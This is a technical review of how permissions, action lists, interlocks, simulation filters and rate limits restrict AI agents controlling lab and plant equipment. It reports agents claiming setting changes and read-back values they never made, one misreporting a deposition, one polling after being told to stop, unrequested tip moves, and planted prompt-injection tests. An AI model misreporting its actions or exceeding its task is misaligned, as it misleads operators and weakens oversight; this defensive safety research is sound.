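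| Tier | Tools added | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Read | 12 | Describe the hardware, recipe language, alarms and interlocks; return the machine's current state, its event log and files from earlier runs |
| Recipe | 4 | Check, upload, start and abort a recipe |
| Manual | 1 | Send a direct command to a device |

An agent with the Recipe tier therefore has 16 tools. Five mechanisms in the control application enforce the tiers.

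The agent server starts only if a licence setting enables it; otherwise, the application opens no network port for agents. An agent needs a key to connect, and the laboratory fixes each key's tier when it issues the key. The application stores only a hash of the key, a scrambled form from which nobody can practically recover the original.

Two installation-wide settings can then lower the tier of every key. If the laboratory disallows the Manual tier, a Manual key works as a Recipe key. If it also disallows the Recipe tier, every key becomes read-only. These settings protect against keys issued with too much access and let the laboratory withdraw control from all its agents in one place.

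The application also checks every incoming command against the key's tier and rejects any command above that tier before it reaches the hardware, so a modified bridge could not gain access by offering the agent an extra tool. Finally, the interlocks run in the part of the program that communicates with the hardware, and they apply equally to the agent's commands and the buttons on the operator's screen.

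The agent that made the mirrors had a Recipe key, so it could not send a direct command to a power supply. When something went wrong, it investigated by writing short test recipes. Its software gave it access to only two tool servers, one for the machine and one for the laboratory notebook. It had no tool for running shell commands, opening files or browsing the web. This restriction is as important as the tiers because it left the agent no obvious route around the control application.

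The Recipe and Manual tiers differ less than their names suggest, because a recipe can open gas valves, set the current of a power supply and move the stage. The Recipe tier mainly controls how the agent reaches the hardware, by requiring a complete recipe that passes a check and stays on record. To limit an agent to approved recipes, a laboratory would need another tier that lets the agent start recipes but not upload them.

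Nobody has deliberately tried to break the coating machine's protections in the way Wang and colleagues tried to break their ion trap's filter. The description of the machine comes from the documentation and source code, and the work's corresponding author owns the company that sells the control software. The paper discloses both facts and does not claim that the protections would withstand an attack.

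The researchers tested whether the agent's access to the notebook was limited to a single project, as intended. Using the agent's own login, they listed the projects, searched for the reference samples and requested the hidden records directly. The server refused the requests and returned nothing from outside the project. They repeated the test after updating the server. A developer could test a machine's permissions in the same way, by using the agent's own key to send each excluded command to an emulator.

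### Interlocks

An interlock is the last enforcement point. Du and colleagues want facilities to put physical limits in the firmware or control system where possible, and in the tool's code otherwise.

An interlock can act only on conditions the machine measures. The coating machine has no sensor for the glass plate it coats. In one run, the operator forgot to load the plate, and the machine completed every step of the recipe on an empty holder.

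An agent may also fail to notice that an interlock has blocked its command. The coating machine's tools return a reply as soon as the control application accepts a request. If an interlock then blocks the action, the refusal appears only in the event log. The agent has to read the log or the device's state after every command. Otherwise, it may report that it opened a valve that is still closed.

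Some machines let staff bypass an interlock for maintenance. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, joint guidance from the US and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC), lists safety-process bypasses among the significant risks of using AI in industrial control. An agent's action list should therefore not include commands that disable an interlock or change its threshold, even if the agent would use them only for diagnosis.

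### Action lists and blocklists

Most of these enforcement points can apply either an action list or a blocklist. The set *A* in Bhattarai and Vu's theorem is an action list, and so are the gateway's list of writable variables and the coating machine's tiers. Juniper's example file is a blocklist.

If an action list omits a harmless command, the agent cannot do part of its job, and somebody notices and adds the command. But the agent can use any dangerous command that a blocklist omits, and nobody may notice the omission until it does. Juniper's example file, for instance, does not block software installation.

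*One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) studied 1,709 blocklists that developers had written for agents on ordinary computers, and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% of them did not block everything they were meant to. Most instruments accept far fewer commands than a computer's operating system, so a careful developer has a better chance of finding every command that should be blocked. But even the vibration board's short command set includes an older reboot command that is easy to miss.

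An action list can also be too loose. A developer who wanted to give the vibration board's agent read-only access might permit every command that ends in a question mark. That pattern would allow `ACQ:SAMPLE?`, which starts a measurement. It is safer to list complete commands and to use a pattern only after checking every command it matches.

A blocklist is still useful where people need a very wide range of commands, as network engineers do when they investigate a fault. It is also a reasonable second layer behind an action list, because it may still block a plain reboot command if somebody later permits a broad tool by mistake. For unattended work on equipment that is expensive to repair, the agent should be limited to the actions on the action list.

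## Why permitted commands still need limits on values, order and timing

Putting a command on an action list permits every use of it. "Move stage" can shift a sample by a tenth of a millimetre or drive it into a detector, and both calls pass a check of the name alone. A range check, such as the 80° tilt limit on dos Reis and Dravid's server, rejects absurd values. But a value inside the range can still do damage if the machine is in the wrong state when the command arrives.

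### Commands, parameters and state

A developer can define the restriction more exactly by treating each request as a triple (*c*, *x*, *s*). Here *c* is the command, *x* its parameters, and *s* the state of the machine at the moment the command would run. The permitted set is then

*P* = {(*c*, *x*, *s*) : *c* ∈ *L*, *x* ∈ *R*(*c*), and *g*(*c*, *x*, *s*) is true}

where *L* is the action list, *R*(*c*) is the range of parameters allowed for that command, and *g* is a condition on the state. The system refuses any request outside *P*. Bhattarai and Vu's checker can apply this definition without changes, because their function σ receives a context along with the action and its parameters, and the machine's state can be part of that context.

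Suppose a microscope stage travels from 0 to 50 mm, and a detector inserted from the side blocks its path beyond 30 mm. The action list contains commands to move the stage, insert the detector and retract it. The move command has a range of 0 to 50 mm and is allowed only if the detector is retracted or the target is no more than 30 mm.

| Request | Detector | In range? | Condition true? | Result |
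|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move stage to 20 mm | Inserted | Yes | Yes | Permit |
| Move stage to 40 mm | Inserted | Yes | No | Refuse |
| Move stage to 40 mm | Retracted | Yes | Yes | Permit |
| Move stage to 60 mm | Retracted | No | Yes | Refuse |

These rules still allow a collision. If the stage is at 40 mm, the agent can insert the detector into it. The insert command has no number to check, so it needs a rule that allows it only when the stage is at 30 mm or less.

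A condition on the stage's current position can still fail while the stage is moving. Suppose the agent sends the stage from 20 to 40 mm at 2 mm per second, and three seconds later asks to insert the detector. The stage is at 26 mm, so the condition is met and the checker permits the request. Two seconds later, the stage reaches the detector's path at 30 mm. The condition must either require that the stage has stopped or check its destination instead of its current position.

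Some limits, such as a cap on the total change in the past hour, also depend on earlier commands. For these, the state *s* has to include a record of recent commands as well as the current readings.

Writing conditions takes much more work than writing ranges. A machine with 20 moving parts has 190 pairs of parts to check for interference. Most pairs can't interfere, but only somebody who knows the machine can tell which ones can.

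### Checking a program by simulating it

An agent that writes whole programs makes the check harder, because a dangerous value may not appear anywhere in the program's text. A loop can raise a voltage by a harmless amount a thousand times. The filter that Wang and colleagues built for their ion trap therefore examines what a program would do to the hardware, in these steps:

1. The filter scans the text for banned constructs, such as calls that would start other software on the host computer.
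2. It runs the program in a simulator on a separate computer, where software models take the place of the real devices. The simulator produces a trace, which lists every hardware operation the program would perform and when.
3. It compares each operation with the limits that the operator has set for that particular device. These cover the frequency, amplitude and phase of radio-frequency signals, output voltages and digital pulses. A single value outside its limits blocks the whole program.
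4. If the program uses a device or method that has no limits in the configuration, the filter blocks it and refers it to the operator, who can add limits for the device or authorise that one call. The operator also decides if the simulator cannot be reached.
5. If every operation passes, the filter issues a token for exactly this call. The token works once, and an altered program needs a new one.

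The comparison in step 3 works the same way however the agent expresses a value. In the team's tests, the filter caught excessive values whether a program set them directly, gave them in the hardware's own units, placed them inside a recorded pulse sequence, or built them up over a loop. The agent may not use the oxygen doser at all, so the doser's permitted range is effectively empty.

How well the filter works depends on how well the operator has configured it. For example, if several channels feed light into one beam, each can be within its own limit while their combined power is too high. The filter catches this only if the operator has also set a limit on the total.

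The filter also checks only the operations in the current program, so it does not recheck a voltage that an earlier program left on. Wang and colleagues regard this as safe because the earlier program passed its own check or an operator set the value. Each value is safe on its own, but values set by two programs can be unsafe together, as with the stage and the detector. In terms of the triple, the filter checks *c* and *x* thoroughly but accounts for only part of *s*.

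Wang and colleagues also give two different accounts of how the filter treats devices with no set limits. They write that it blocks such a device and asks a person, but their table of the filter's boundaries lists undeclared channels as out of scope and allowed through. A laboratory that adopts the filter should test this case before relying on it.

The simulator also does not yet model every feature of the device drivers, so the trace can differ from what the hardware does.

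### Programs that branch on a measurement

The simulator at Duke has no real ions to measure, so it always returns zero, the result for a dark ion, when a program reads the detector's photon count. The program then takes the branch for a dark ion, and the trace contains nothing from the other branch. If a program applies a weak pulse to a dark ion and a strong one to a bright ion, the filter checks only the weak pulse.

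Simulating both branches would solve this for one measurement, but the number of paths doubles with each further measurement. A program that chooses its next step after each of *n* measurements, each with two possible results, has 2ⁿ paths, so twenty measurements give more than a million. Each point in the laboratory's calibration scans comes from 100 repetitions, and a program that made a choice after every repetition would have about 10³⁰ paths.

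Loops can be harder to check. A program may repeat a step until the ion turns bright, so the number of repetitions is not known beforehand. No checker can determine, for every such program, whether the loop will end.

The automatic check therefore guarantees safety only for programs whose hardware operations do not depend on a measurement. The filter scans the program text and rejects any program in which it detects such a dependence, but it will miss some.

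This limit had little effect on the Duke team's calibrations, which fix every pulse before the detector takes its first reading. The agent can study the results afterwards and submit a new program, which goes through the same check. But it cannot write experiments that have to react while they run, such as one that resets an ion only when a measurement shows the need.

Some limits can be enforced in the equipment itself, so that they hold whichever branch the program takes. For example, an amplifier can cap signal strength. But the amplifier has no record of the order of operations on other devices, so the simulation would still be worth running.

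### Limits on how much and how often

Slow equipment needs limits that apply over time. At the Korean air-handling plant, the test chamber has a time constant of about three hours, so ten minutes after a change in the supply-air temperature, only about a twentieth of the eventual effect has appeared. An agent that sees no result may ask for another degree, and then another. Each request is small and within range, but by the time the chamber responds, the setting is far too high.

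Joo and Kim send every command from their agents through a single software safety layer, which applies the checks in this table. The last five checks belong to a guard that the plant's software applies to any automated setpoint change. In the live runs, the layer refused 25 of the 61 commands it received.

| Check | What it prevents | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| The setting is on the list for this run | Changes to equipment the task does not involve | 15 |
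| The value is within the permitted range | Extreme values | 0 |
| No person has changed the plant recently | Interference with somebody's work | 0 |
| The value is within the guard's absolute limits | Extreme values, if the run's own range is wrong | 0 |
| The step is small enough | Sudden jumps | 1 |
| The total change in the past hour is small enough | Many small changes in quick succession | 0 |
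| The cumulative change is small enough | A gradual move far from the starting point | 9 |
| Enough time has passed since the last change | A second change before the plant has responded | 0 |

If a command passes, the layer writes the new value, reads it back from the controller and records the result. It records refused commands too.

The check for recent human changes is sensible at a shared plant because somebody who has just changed a setting probably had a reason, and the agent may have no way of learning it. The coating machine in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* has a cruder version of the same protection, a local mode in which the control software rejects recipes from the agent. The software rejected three uploads for this reason without relying on the agent's cooperation, and the agent kept checking whether the mode had changed, although its instructions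 were to stop.

Joo and Kim carried out 14 live runs, and in each one the agent could change one setting. In eight of them, the goal was to make the air leaving the chamber slightly less dry by raising its dew point from below −24 °C to between −24 and −21 °C. The agent could set the air handler's humidity between 3% and 7%. In the other six, the goal was to warm the chamber by 0.6 °C, and any rise between 0.3 and 0.9 °C counted as success. Here the agent could set the supply-air temperature between 15 and 21 °C.

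The agents reached the target band in 12 of the 14 runs. All eight dew-point runs reached it, 15 to 21 minutes after the first accepted command. In one, the agent raised the humidity setting from 5% to 6%, then cut it to 5.5% when the dew point neared the top of the band.

Four of the six temperature runs succeeded, after 57 to 65 minutes. The other two began on weekdays, when the chamber was still warm from other people's experiments. The agent sent no command for three hours in one of these runs, and the other run stopped after 41 minutes, so neither shows whether the chamber could have reached the temperature band.

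The temperature results are weaker evidence of control than the dew-point results. According to Joo and Kim, the chamber warms by 0.15 to 0.2 °C for each degree the supply air temperature rises, and the guard allowed a cumulative change of 3 °C. With a three-hour time constant, a 3 °C rise would warm the chamber by no more than about 0.17 °C in the first hour, yet in the successful runs it had warmed by at least 0.3 °C by about then. The chamber may also have been warming for other reasons, and there were no runs without an agent for comparison.

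The guard was tight. By the same figures, the full 3 °C allowance would eventually have warmed the chamber by 0.45 to 0.6 °C, so an agent aiming for exactly 0.6 °C could easily reach the limit. One agent did, and it kept asking for more until the layer had refused five commands in a row, which ended the run.

No setpoint changed during the runs except through the layer, and every run ended with the original value restored. The zeros in the table are less informative because nobody else changed the plant during any run, so the check for recent human changes had nothing to catch. There were also no runs without the layer, which would have been risky on shared equipment, so the harm it prevented is unknown.

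### Permitted commands that nobody asked for

An agent can also send a command that is permitted and within its limits but unrelated to the request. AILA did this when it moved the microscope's tip during a simple change of cantilever. Mandal and colleagues, who tested the agent on 100 tasks with three trials each, call this *sleepwalking*. When they asked GPT-4o to take an image and calculate the friction of the surface, it again did more than they had asked.

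GPT-4o failed in 29% of its 300 trials, mostly because of errors in the code it wrote. In about 17 trials (5.7%), it failed to follow instructions, a category that includes sleepwalking. Other models behaved similarly. Chance variation is an unlikely explanation because the researchers ran every model at a temperature of zero, the setting with the least randomness. Sometimes the final answer was still correct, so a test that checked only the answer would have missed the problem.

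Mandal and colleagues say the extra tip movements went beyond the agent's guidelines. The agent had permission to move the tip but no reason to do so in this task.

A separate action list for each task can make that distinction, unlike a single list for the whole instrument. With a list for each task, a request to change the cantilever would unlock only the operations needed for the change. The air-handling plant uses this approach, allowing agents to change only one setting per run. Its first check refused 15 commands, all for settings that the plant can change, including the drying rotor and the fan. A plant-wide list would have passed these commands on to the remaining checks. The agents did not know which setting each run allowed, so better instructions would probably have prevented many of these requests. But the check would still be needed for an agent that ignores its instructions.

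The models that Mandal and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier. *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (Johnson and Abshire, 2026) is a newer comparison of five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, both from late 2025. Johnson and Abshire work for Zeiss, which makes the X-ray microscopes in the study. Their 1,949 runs covered 53 tests and 105 versions of an agent, using a simulator and several real microscopes.

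Many tests of a single action, such as moving an axis, passed with almost every version that worked at all, but several of the long workflows, which combine set-up, imaging and analysis, failed with most versions. Errors on this microscope therefore arise mainly from how commands combine, and limits on single values help least with such errors. A failed run was not necessarily dangerous, because a run had to meet every criterion for its test to pass. Some agents failed because they reached the goal without calling the expected tool.

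Agents made up of a supervising model and a worker model more often exceeded the limits on time, model calls or tool calls. Johnson and Abshire relate this to earlier reports of agents that carry on after the task is effectively finished. A cap on tool calls is a simple protection against this, since it works even when each further call is within its limits. The study is good evidence that newer models can carry out single commands reliably, but it only weakly supports conclusions about whether they still move things that nobody asked them to move. Its pass rate combines correct results, expected tool calls and operating limits, so it does not show how often this happened.

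Fixed tools can also reduce the number of values that need limits. Stage corrections and magnification were more reliable than image analysis because fixed, calibrated tools calculated them, while the agent wrote new Python code to find defects in each image. If a tool can centre the sample by itself, the agent never has to supply a coordinate that could be wrong.

### Accepted commands and completed commands

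To enforce any condition on the machine's state, the checker must determine whether the last command has finished. A tool's reply is often not enough to establish this. The coating machine, for example, replies before the valve, power supply or shutter has done anything. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* therefore recommends making a second call after each command to read the state of the device or the recipe, which it calls *verify-after-command*.

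In the second attempt of the first run on the real machine, which deposits material using an electrical discharge in gas, no discharge started. The agent missed this because of the out-of-date power-supply reading, and a researcher ordered the abort. The agent later reported that part of a layer had been deposited in that run, when nothing had. Its instructions came to include a check that both discharges are burning before any material reaches the sample. This check is a condition on the machine's state, but it is weaker than a condition in the control software because the agent applies it itself.

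The live runs at the Korean plant give a stronger reason not to leave such checks to the agent. In at least 4 of the 14 runs, the agent reported changing settings that it had not changed. In one temperature run, it sent no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes, and for four of them it gave values it claimed to have read back. It noticed twice that the setting had not changed, and attributed this to the plant both times.

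Joo and Kim also counted the factual claims unsupported by the prompt or the tool results of the same turn. These made up 24% to 68% of the claims in a run with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, and 4% to 19% with gpt-5.6-sol, a closed model that read the plant's data at every turn. In two GLM-5.2 runs, the software put the current readings in every prompt and asked again if the model answered without calling a tool. Unsupported claims made up 31% to 38% of the total in those runs, compared with 47% to 59% in similar runs without these measures, but the runs with the measures were also shorter.

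An agent that invents its read-back values cannot reliably verify its own commands. The tool should verify them, as the plant's safety layer does, and include the measured value and the time of measurement in its reply. Anyone investigating what happened later should consult the safety layer's log before the agent's summary.

A developer also has to decide when a command counts as complete. Reading a setpoint back confirms only that the controller has stored the number, and at this plant the air may take an hour to warm. A command to move a stage might count as complete when the motor has stopped and the position is within a few micrometres of the target. A condition that depends on an earlier command should use the physical result wherever the machine can measure it.

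### What limits cannot detect

A request can satisfy every part of the definition and still be pointless. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a program can stay within all the hardware limits and run a meaningless sequence of pulses. They deliberately built the filter without a check for whether an experiment makes sense, so that its guarantee would stay simple enough to verify. They expect the agent to notice senseless results and correct the program in the next round.

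Results from the coating machine cast some doubt on that. Each mirror started with a layer of ruthenium, meant to be 19.7 nm thick, that helps the rest of the stack stick to the glass. The agent calculated the deposition time from a rate measured on layers of about 1.5 nm, and the ruthenium layer came out at about 13 nm in all four mirrors. The recipe for the first two mirrors had passed the machine's validator without a warning.

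When the agent received measurements of the finished mirrors, it corrected the layers above the ruthenium layer. But it kept the old deposition time for the ruthenium, even after a new analysis had put that layer's thickness at 13.1 nm. It used the last deposition to measure the ruthenium rate separately, but the experiments ended before anyone could test the revised time. Repeating an experiment corrects an error only if somebody measures the right quantity and the agent uses the measurement.

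The coating laboratory keeps several of its process rules in a written procedure that the operator applies, rather than in the machine. They include limits on how fast the power may rise, how thick a layer may be and how long a run may last. Software could enforce most of these rules, and it would then catch some senseless recipes, such as one where a typing error makes a layer a hundred times too thick. It would not have caught the ruthenium error, because 420 seconds is a reasonable time for a layer.

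These limits can fail when a sensor is faulty, because the checker evaluates the condition *g* using the measured state. If the switch that reports the detector's position sticks at "retracted", the checker in the earlier example will permit a move to 40 mm even when the detector is in the way.

A fault that develops slowly is harder to notice than a stuck switch. In November 2026, the Swedish electronics news site etn.se reported on a test at the research institute RISE, where AI agents supervised a timber kiln in a simulated sawmill. The agents monitored the drying, diagnosed faults and could request actions within preset limits. A humidity sensor gradually began to give wrong readings. None of the models identified the fault, no alarm went off, and the simulated timber was damaged.

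The preset limits could not prevent this, because an agent can spoil the wood with commands that all look reasonable for the displayed humidity. Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, told etn.se that an agent is only as good as what its tools let it see, and as dangerous as what they let it do. The article names no models and gives no scores, so the test is weak evidence of how the strongest current models would perform. It also does not mention whether the agents had a second measurement that could have revealed the drift. Without one, a human operator might have missed it too.

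RISE is working on ways to describe each sensor to the agent, including what it measures, where it is, its unit and which values are plausible. A temperature of 50 °C, for example, is normal in a kiln but could mean a serious fault in a cooling system. These descriptions should help the agent spot readings that are plainly wrong for their location, but they would help less with a sensor that drifts slowly within the plausible range.

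At the Korean plant, the description given to the agents includes known sensor faults. Relative humidity sensors are unreliable below about 5%, where the plant mostly runs, so its operating rules give priority to dew-point sensors. One dew-point sensor inside the chamber reads too high, and nobody uses it for decisions. The agents have this information only because somebody had already found the faults.

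To find a new fault, the software needs an independent measurement to compare with the sensor's reading. In a kiln, it could weigh a sample board during drying, work out how much water the board has lost, and call an operator if the result no longer agrees with the humidity reading.

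## What the restrictions gain in safety and cost in capability

Leaving a command off an action list prevents some accidents but rules out some useful work. The lost work is easy to notice because somebody has to do it by hand, while nobody sees the accidents that were prevented. A developer can use a rough calculation to compare the two on the same scale and find which of their guesses affect the result most.

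### What a command is worth

Suppose an agent could do several tasks for a laboratory. Task *i* needs a set of commands *Cᵢ* and would save *vᵢ* hours of staff time a week. The agent can do the task only if every command in *Cᵢ* is on the action list *L*. Each command *c* on the list also has a weekly chance *p*(*c*) of serious misuse, which would cost *d*(*c*) hours of repairs and lost work. The net value of the list, in hours a week, is

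*N*(*L*) = (sum of *vᵢ* over all tasks with *Cᵢ* ⊆ *L*) − (sum of *p*(*c*) × *d*(*c*) over all *c* in *L*)

Adding a command is worthwhile when the tasks it makes possible are worth more than its expected loss, *p* × *d*.

The value of a command depends on which other commands are allowed. Suppose that focusing a microscope would save 2 hours a week and needs one command to move a lens and another to take an image, each with an expected loss of 0.3 hours a week. Allowing either command alone saves no time and lowers the net value by 0.3 hours. Allowing both raises it by 1.4 hours. A developer who starts with an empty list and judges the commands one at a time would reject both.

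Tasks can also share a command. If allowing the agent to move the stage has an expected loss of 1 hour, and two tasks that need this command save 0.7 hours each, neither task alone justifies allowing it, but the two together do. It is therefore better to start by choosing which combination of tasks the list should support. With 20 candidate commands, there are about a million possible lists. A computer can compare them all, but the estimates are rarely precise enough to justify doing so.

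The formula assumes that the losses add up, which is often wrong. An agent that can move a stage but not a detector can only hit a detector that somebody else has inserted, while an agent that controls both can cause the collision by itself. For commands like these, the developer should estimate the loss for the pair.

This calculation in hours applies only to commands that can harm equipment, samples or data but not people, because nobody should risk injuring someone to save half an hour of work. Even for these commands, an average can mislead, since a laboratory with one irreplaceable specimen may sensibly turn down a command that saves more time than it loses in the long run.

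### An invented example: restart and firmware

In an example with invented figures, an agent needs to restart a device in three tasks a week, and each task saves 30 minutes of staff time. Each week there is a 0.2% chance that the agent restarts the device at a bad moment and causes a loss of 200 hours. The developer could require a person's approval, which takes 5 minutes per task and reduces the chance of the accident to a tenth of what it was.

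| Option | Time saved (hours a week) | Approval time | Expected loss | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude restart | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Permit restart | 1.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Permit with approval | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 1.21 |

Requiring approval is slightly better. The trade-off is much worse for a firmware command. If letting the agent install updates would save 0.02 hours a week, or about an hour a year, and the expected loss is 0.2 hours a week, the command should stay off the list. Requiring approval would not change this, because even with a tenfold cut in the risk, the expected loss would equal the time saved, and approving the updates would take additional time.

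The 0.2% is the least certain figure, since it corresponds to one accident in almost ten years, but the decision doesn't depend on it very much. With the other figures unchanged, approval is the best option for any weekly chance of an accident between about 0.14% and 6.25%. Below that range it is better to permit restarts freely, and above it to exclude them.

The assumption about approval matters more. If the person approving the restarts is in a hurry and catches only half of the bad ones, the net gain falls to 1.05 hours, which is less than with no approval. Approval is worthwhile here only if it prevents at least five out of every eight accidents. If one of the three restarts comes at night, when nobody is there to approve it, and the agent has to abandon the task, the net gain drops to about 0.8 hours.

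### Hiding risky tools in a software test

The gain in safety is easiest to measure in simulated software, where an accident does no physical damage. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) built a benchmark with 100 tools for calendars, e-mail and files, and compared several ways of choosing which tools an agent sees at each step of a task.

The paper's own method starts from a description of each tool, which lists the facts it needs and produces, its risk, and the conditions that must be met before anyone may use it. Software uses these descriptions to find a route from the current situation to the goal, then shows the agent only the tools for the next step. It hides any tool that changes something until the required authorisation is in place. For example, the tool that sends an e-mail appears only after a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. If an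 authorisation is missing, the software offers a tool that can obtain it or, if none exists, stops and asks for a person.

The benchmark has 182 tasks, of which 80 include a tempting but unauthorised risky tool. For each of these 80, Iyer and Babu wrote an instruction to misuse such a tool, in three wordings, and planted it in an e-mail or file. The agent in the main test was a simple script that followed every planted instruction if the necessary tool was visible to it.

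| Tools shown at each step | Average number of risky tools visible | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 26 | 100% | 100% |
| The ten that best match the request's keywords | 2.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Those that could run at this point | 1.51 | 75% | 100% |
| Those needed for the next step | 0.20 | 25% | 100% |
| Those needed for the next step and authorised | 0.18 | 0% | 100% |

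The second row shows that a short list of tools can still be unsafe. Keyword matching removed about nine-tenths of the risky tools, yet every attack still succeeded because the tool the attacker wanted was among those left. The last two rows show almost the same number of risky tools, and the remaining attacks failed only because the software also checked whether each tool was authorised.

The zero in the last row follows largely from the design, because the benchmark's software rejects calls to any tool that is not on the current menu. The test does show that the filter hid the right tools at the right times without blocking legitimate work.

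Iyer and Babu repeated the last two conditions with seven language models, including Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every model called the forbidden tool in 25% of the attack trials without the authorisation check and in none with it. All completed every task that needed authorisation. The identical 25% is weak evidence of how well the models resist attacks, because it is the share of tasks in which the weaker filter exposed the target. Where possible, the software also forced the model to choose a tool at every step, which left it little room to refuse.

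A badly adjusted filter reduced capability. The filter chooses the route with the lowest score, counting one point for each tool plus a penalty. The penalty is a weight λ times 0 for tools that only read, 1 for reversible changes and 4 for irreversible ones. With λ = 0.5, a single irreversible step scores 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, which is less than a safe route of four steps. The filter then chooses the irreversible step but hides its tool because it is not authorised, and the task stops. Half of the tasks that needed authorisation failed at this setting. With λ = 2, the irreversible step scores 9, so the filter takes the safe route, and no task failed.

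The protection also disappears if an attacker can forge the authorisation. When Iyer and Babu let planted text mark a tool as authorised, the attack success rate returned to 25% of trials. On a machine, a restart tool might appear only when an operator has agreed and a reading shows that no job is running. The agreement and the reading would both have to come from somewhere the agent cannot write to.

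These results are for office software, with tasks and attacks that Iyer and Babu wrote themselves. The results also don't show whether restrictions make an agent more or less capable, because the scripted agent completed every task even with all 100 tools available. A language model might do worse with that many tools.

### Whether fewer tools improve tool choice

Developers often assume that a model chooses better from a shorter list of tools. Du, Luo and colleagues (2026) built an agent for X-ray microscopes at the Advanced Photon Source. In *Experiment automation agents*, they write that performance commonly degrades when a model has too many tools, but they did not test this. They did test five models with a single image-acquisition tool, asking each for four images on a square grid. Each model, from GPT-4o to Gemini 3 Pro Preview, made all 40 expected calls over ten trials.

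*How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. In its experiments, a program ranked tools by how well they matched a request, and the agent saw either the top five or a list whose length varied with the request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right tool 93.1% of the time with the varying lists, which were usually shorter, and 87.1% of the time with five. When the right tool was on the list but not ranked first, the difference was larger, at 76.8% against 60.9%.

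A short list can also leave out the tool the agent needs. In one of their tests, with 370 functions, the varying lists averaged only 1.4 tools and included the right one for 85.0% of requests. A fixed list of five included it for 97.5%. This is the same trade-off as in the model above, where an agent cannot do the task if a command it needs is missing.

Repantis and colleagues score a shortlist of tools by comparing how often it includes the right one with how often a random shortlist would. If one of *N* tools is right and the agent sees *K* of them, a random shortlist includes it with probability *K*/*N*. The score is log₂ of the ratio of the actual rate to *K*/*N*. For a device with 20 tools, a shortlist of ten that always includes the right one scores log₂(1/0.5) = 1, so it is only twice as good as a random one. There is much less to gain from filtering 20 tools than from filtering thousands.

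Most of the other evidence concerns lists far longer than a device needs:

- *JTPRO* (2026) reports that models chose tools less accurately with 1,000 tools than with 500. Rewriting the instructions and tool descriptions recovered some of the loss, and raised the overall success of OpenAI's o3-mini by 13.2 percentage points with 1,000 tools.
- In *RS-Claw* (2026), an agent for analysing satellite and aerial images lost accuracy steadily as its full list of tools grew. The loss was more gradual when it loaded tool descriptions only as it needed them.
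- *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) applies a result about documents to tools. When a model received 100 search results instead of 10, the right one was more likely to be among them, but the model's accuracy fell from 66% to 50%.

*OSWorld-MCP* (2025) shows how such comparisons can mislead. Agents that operated a desktop computer did much worse on tasks with many available tools, but the number of tools explains at most part of the drop. The tasks themselves were harder, since agents that used only the screen also tended to do worse on them.

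Filtering also fails to prevent many mistakes. In *ToolMenuBench* (2026), agents with a filtered menu completed between 84.4% and 90.6% of tasks, depending on which kind of misleading tool the testers had added, but still made about 0.4 wrong calls per task. In *ToolRobustBench* (2026), choosing a tool was rarely the main difficulty. Seven models averaged a 97.9% success rate under normal conditions and 91.8% when the testers altered the tools' interfaces. When the testers corrupted or cut short the tools' results, success fell to 45.5%.

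That last figure matters more for equipment than the number of tools. The coating machine's agent had 16 tools and the proposed nanoprobe agent has five, so removing a few more would probably not improve either agent's choices much. Wrong readings are a common problem on real machines, as with the coating machine's out-of-date power-supply values. A developer should therefore exclude tools based on how much harm they could do and whether the task needs them, and put any remaining effort into making the permitted tools' results reliable.

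### What restricted agents achieved on hardware

Nearly all of these tests took place in software. For physical equipment, researchers have reported what restricted agents accomplished, but they have not repeated the work with a longer list of permitted commands to see how much the restrictions limited the agents.

The ion-trap agent at Duke did substantial work within its limits. Wang and colleagues used short prompts to ask it for five calibration routines, each relying on the earlier ones. The first slows the trapped ions with laser light, the second finds the frequency of a particular transition, and the third removes most of the ions' remaining vibration. The last two measure how a laser pulse changes an ion's state and how long that state stays stable. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the programs itself, and the filter checked each one before it ran.

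The agent needed no advice in four of the five stages, although the operator supplied facts such as the laser's alignment and power. In the third stage, the operator told the agent to take more measurements per point and to judge its fits more strictly. The operator also asked for a faster sequence, and the agent rewrote the program to run in 19 milliseconds instead of about 80. By the end, the agent had cooled two vibrations to averages of 0.20 and 0.45 quanta (the smallest units of vibration), close to the lowest level physics allows.

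A harder task was to cancel the magnetic noise from the building's 60 Hz power supply. The agent measured the noise with the ions and sent a correcting waveform to a separate generator, which it could use only with an operator's authorisation. The signal first collapsed after about 180 microseconds without the correction, but the ion's state stayed coherent for about 1,480 microseconds with it. Wang and colleagues got almost the same coherence time by timing each measurement to the power supply's cycle, which is good evidence that the waveform cancelled the noise.

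The agent needed repeated advice from the operator to reach this result, but the safety filter was not the obstacle, and a longer action list would not have fixed the problem. The agent kept adjusting the waveform's overall strength and delay long after that had stopped helping, and the operator had to suggest a different approach. When Wang and colleagues later asked the model the same physics questions separately, it answered them correctly.

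The filter also approved all 631 realistic calibration scripts used to check for false alarms. If these were a random sample of the laboratory's future work, the true rate of false rejections would probably be below 0.5%. But they cover the kinds of calibration the agent had already built, so the filter could wrongly reject unfamiliar experiments more often. In adversarial tests, it blocked the kinds of code it was built to block but missed some deliberately disguised code. Wang and colleagues suggest catching such code by accepting only programming constructs on an approved list, though they expect this change to block some legitimate programs too.

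They also plan to compare the agent's calibrations with the laboratory's hand-written routines. Until then, the results show that a restricted agent can do useful work, but not how much of a physicist's work it can replace.

Success is easier to judge with the coating machine because the researchers defined it in advance. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, a mirror passed if the average thickness of its layer pairs was within 3% of 6.85 nanometres. The first two mirrors were off by about 20%. The agent used their measurements to calculate new deposition rates, assuming that each layer starts to grow about six seconds late. It then cut the carbon deposition time from 133 to 104 seconds and raised the ruthenium time from 31 to 37 seconds. The next mirror was off by 2.26%, and after another correction the last was off by 0.79%.

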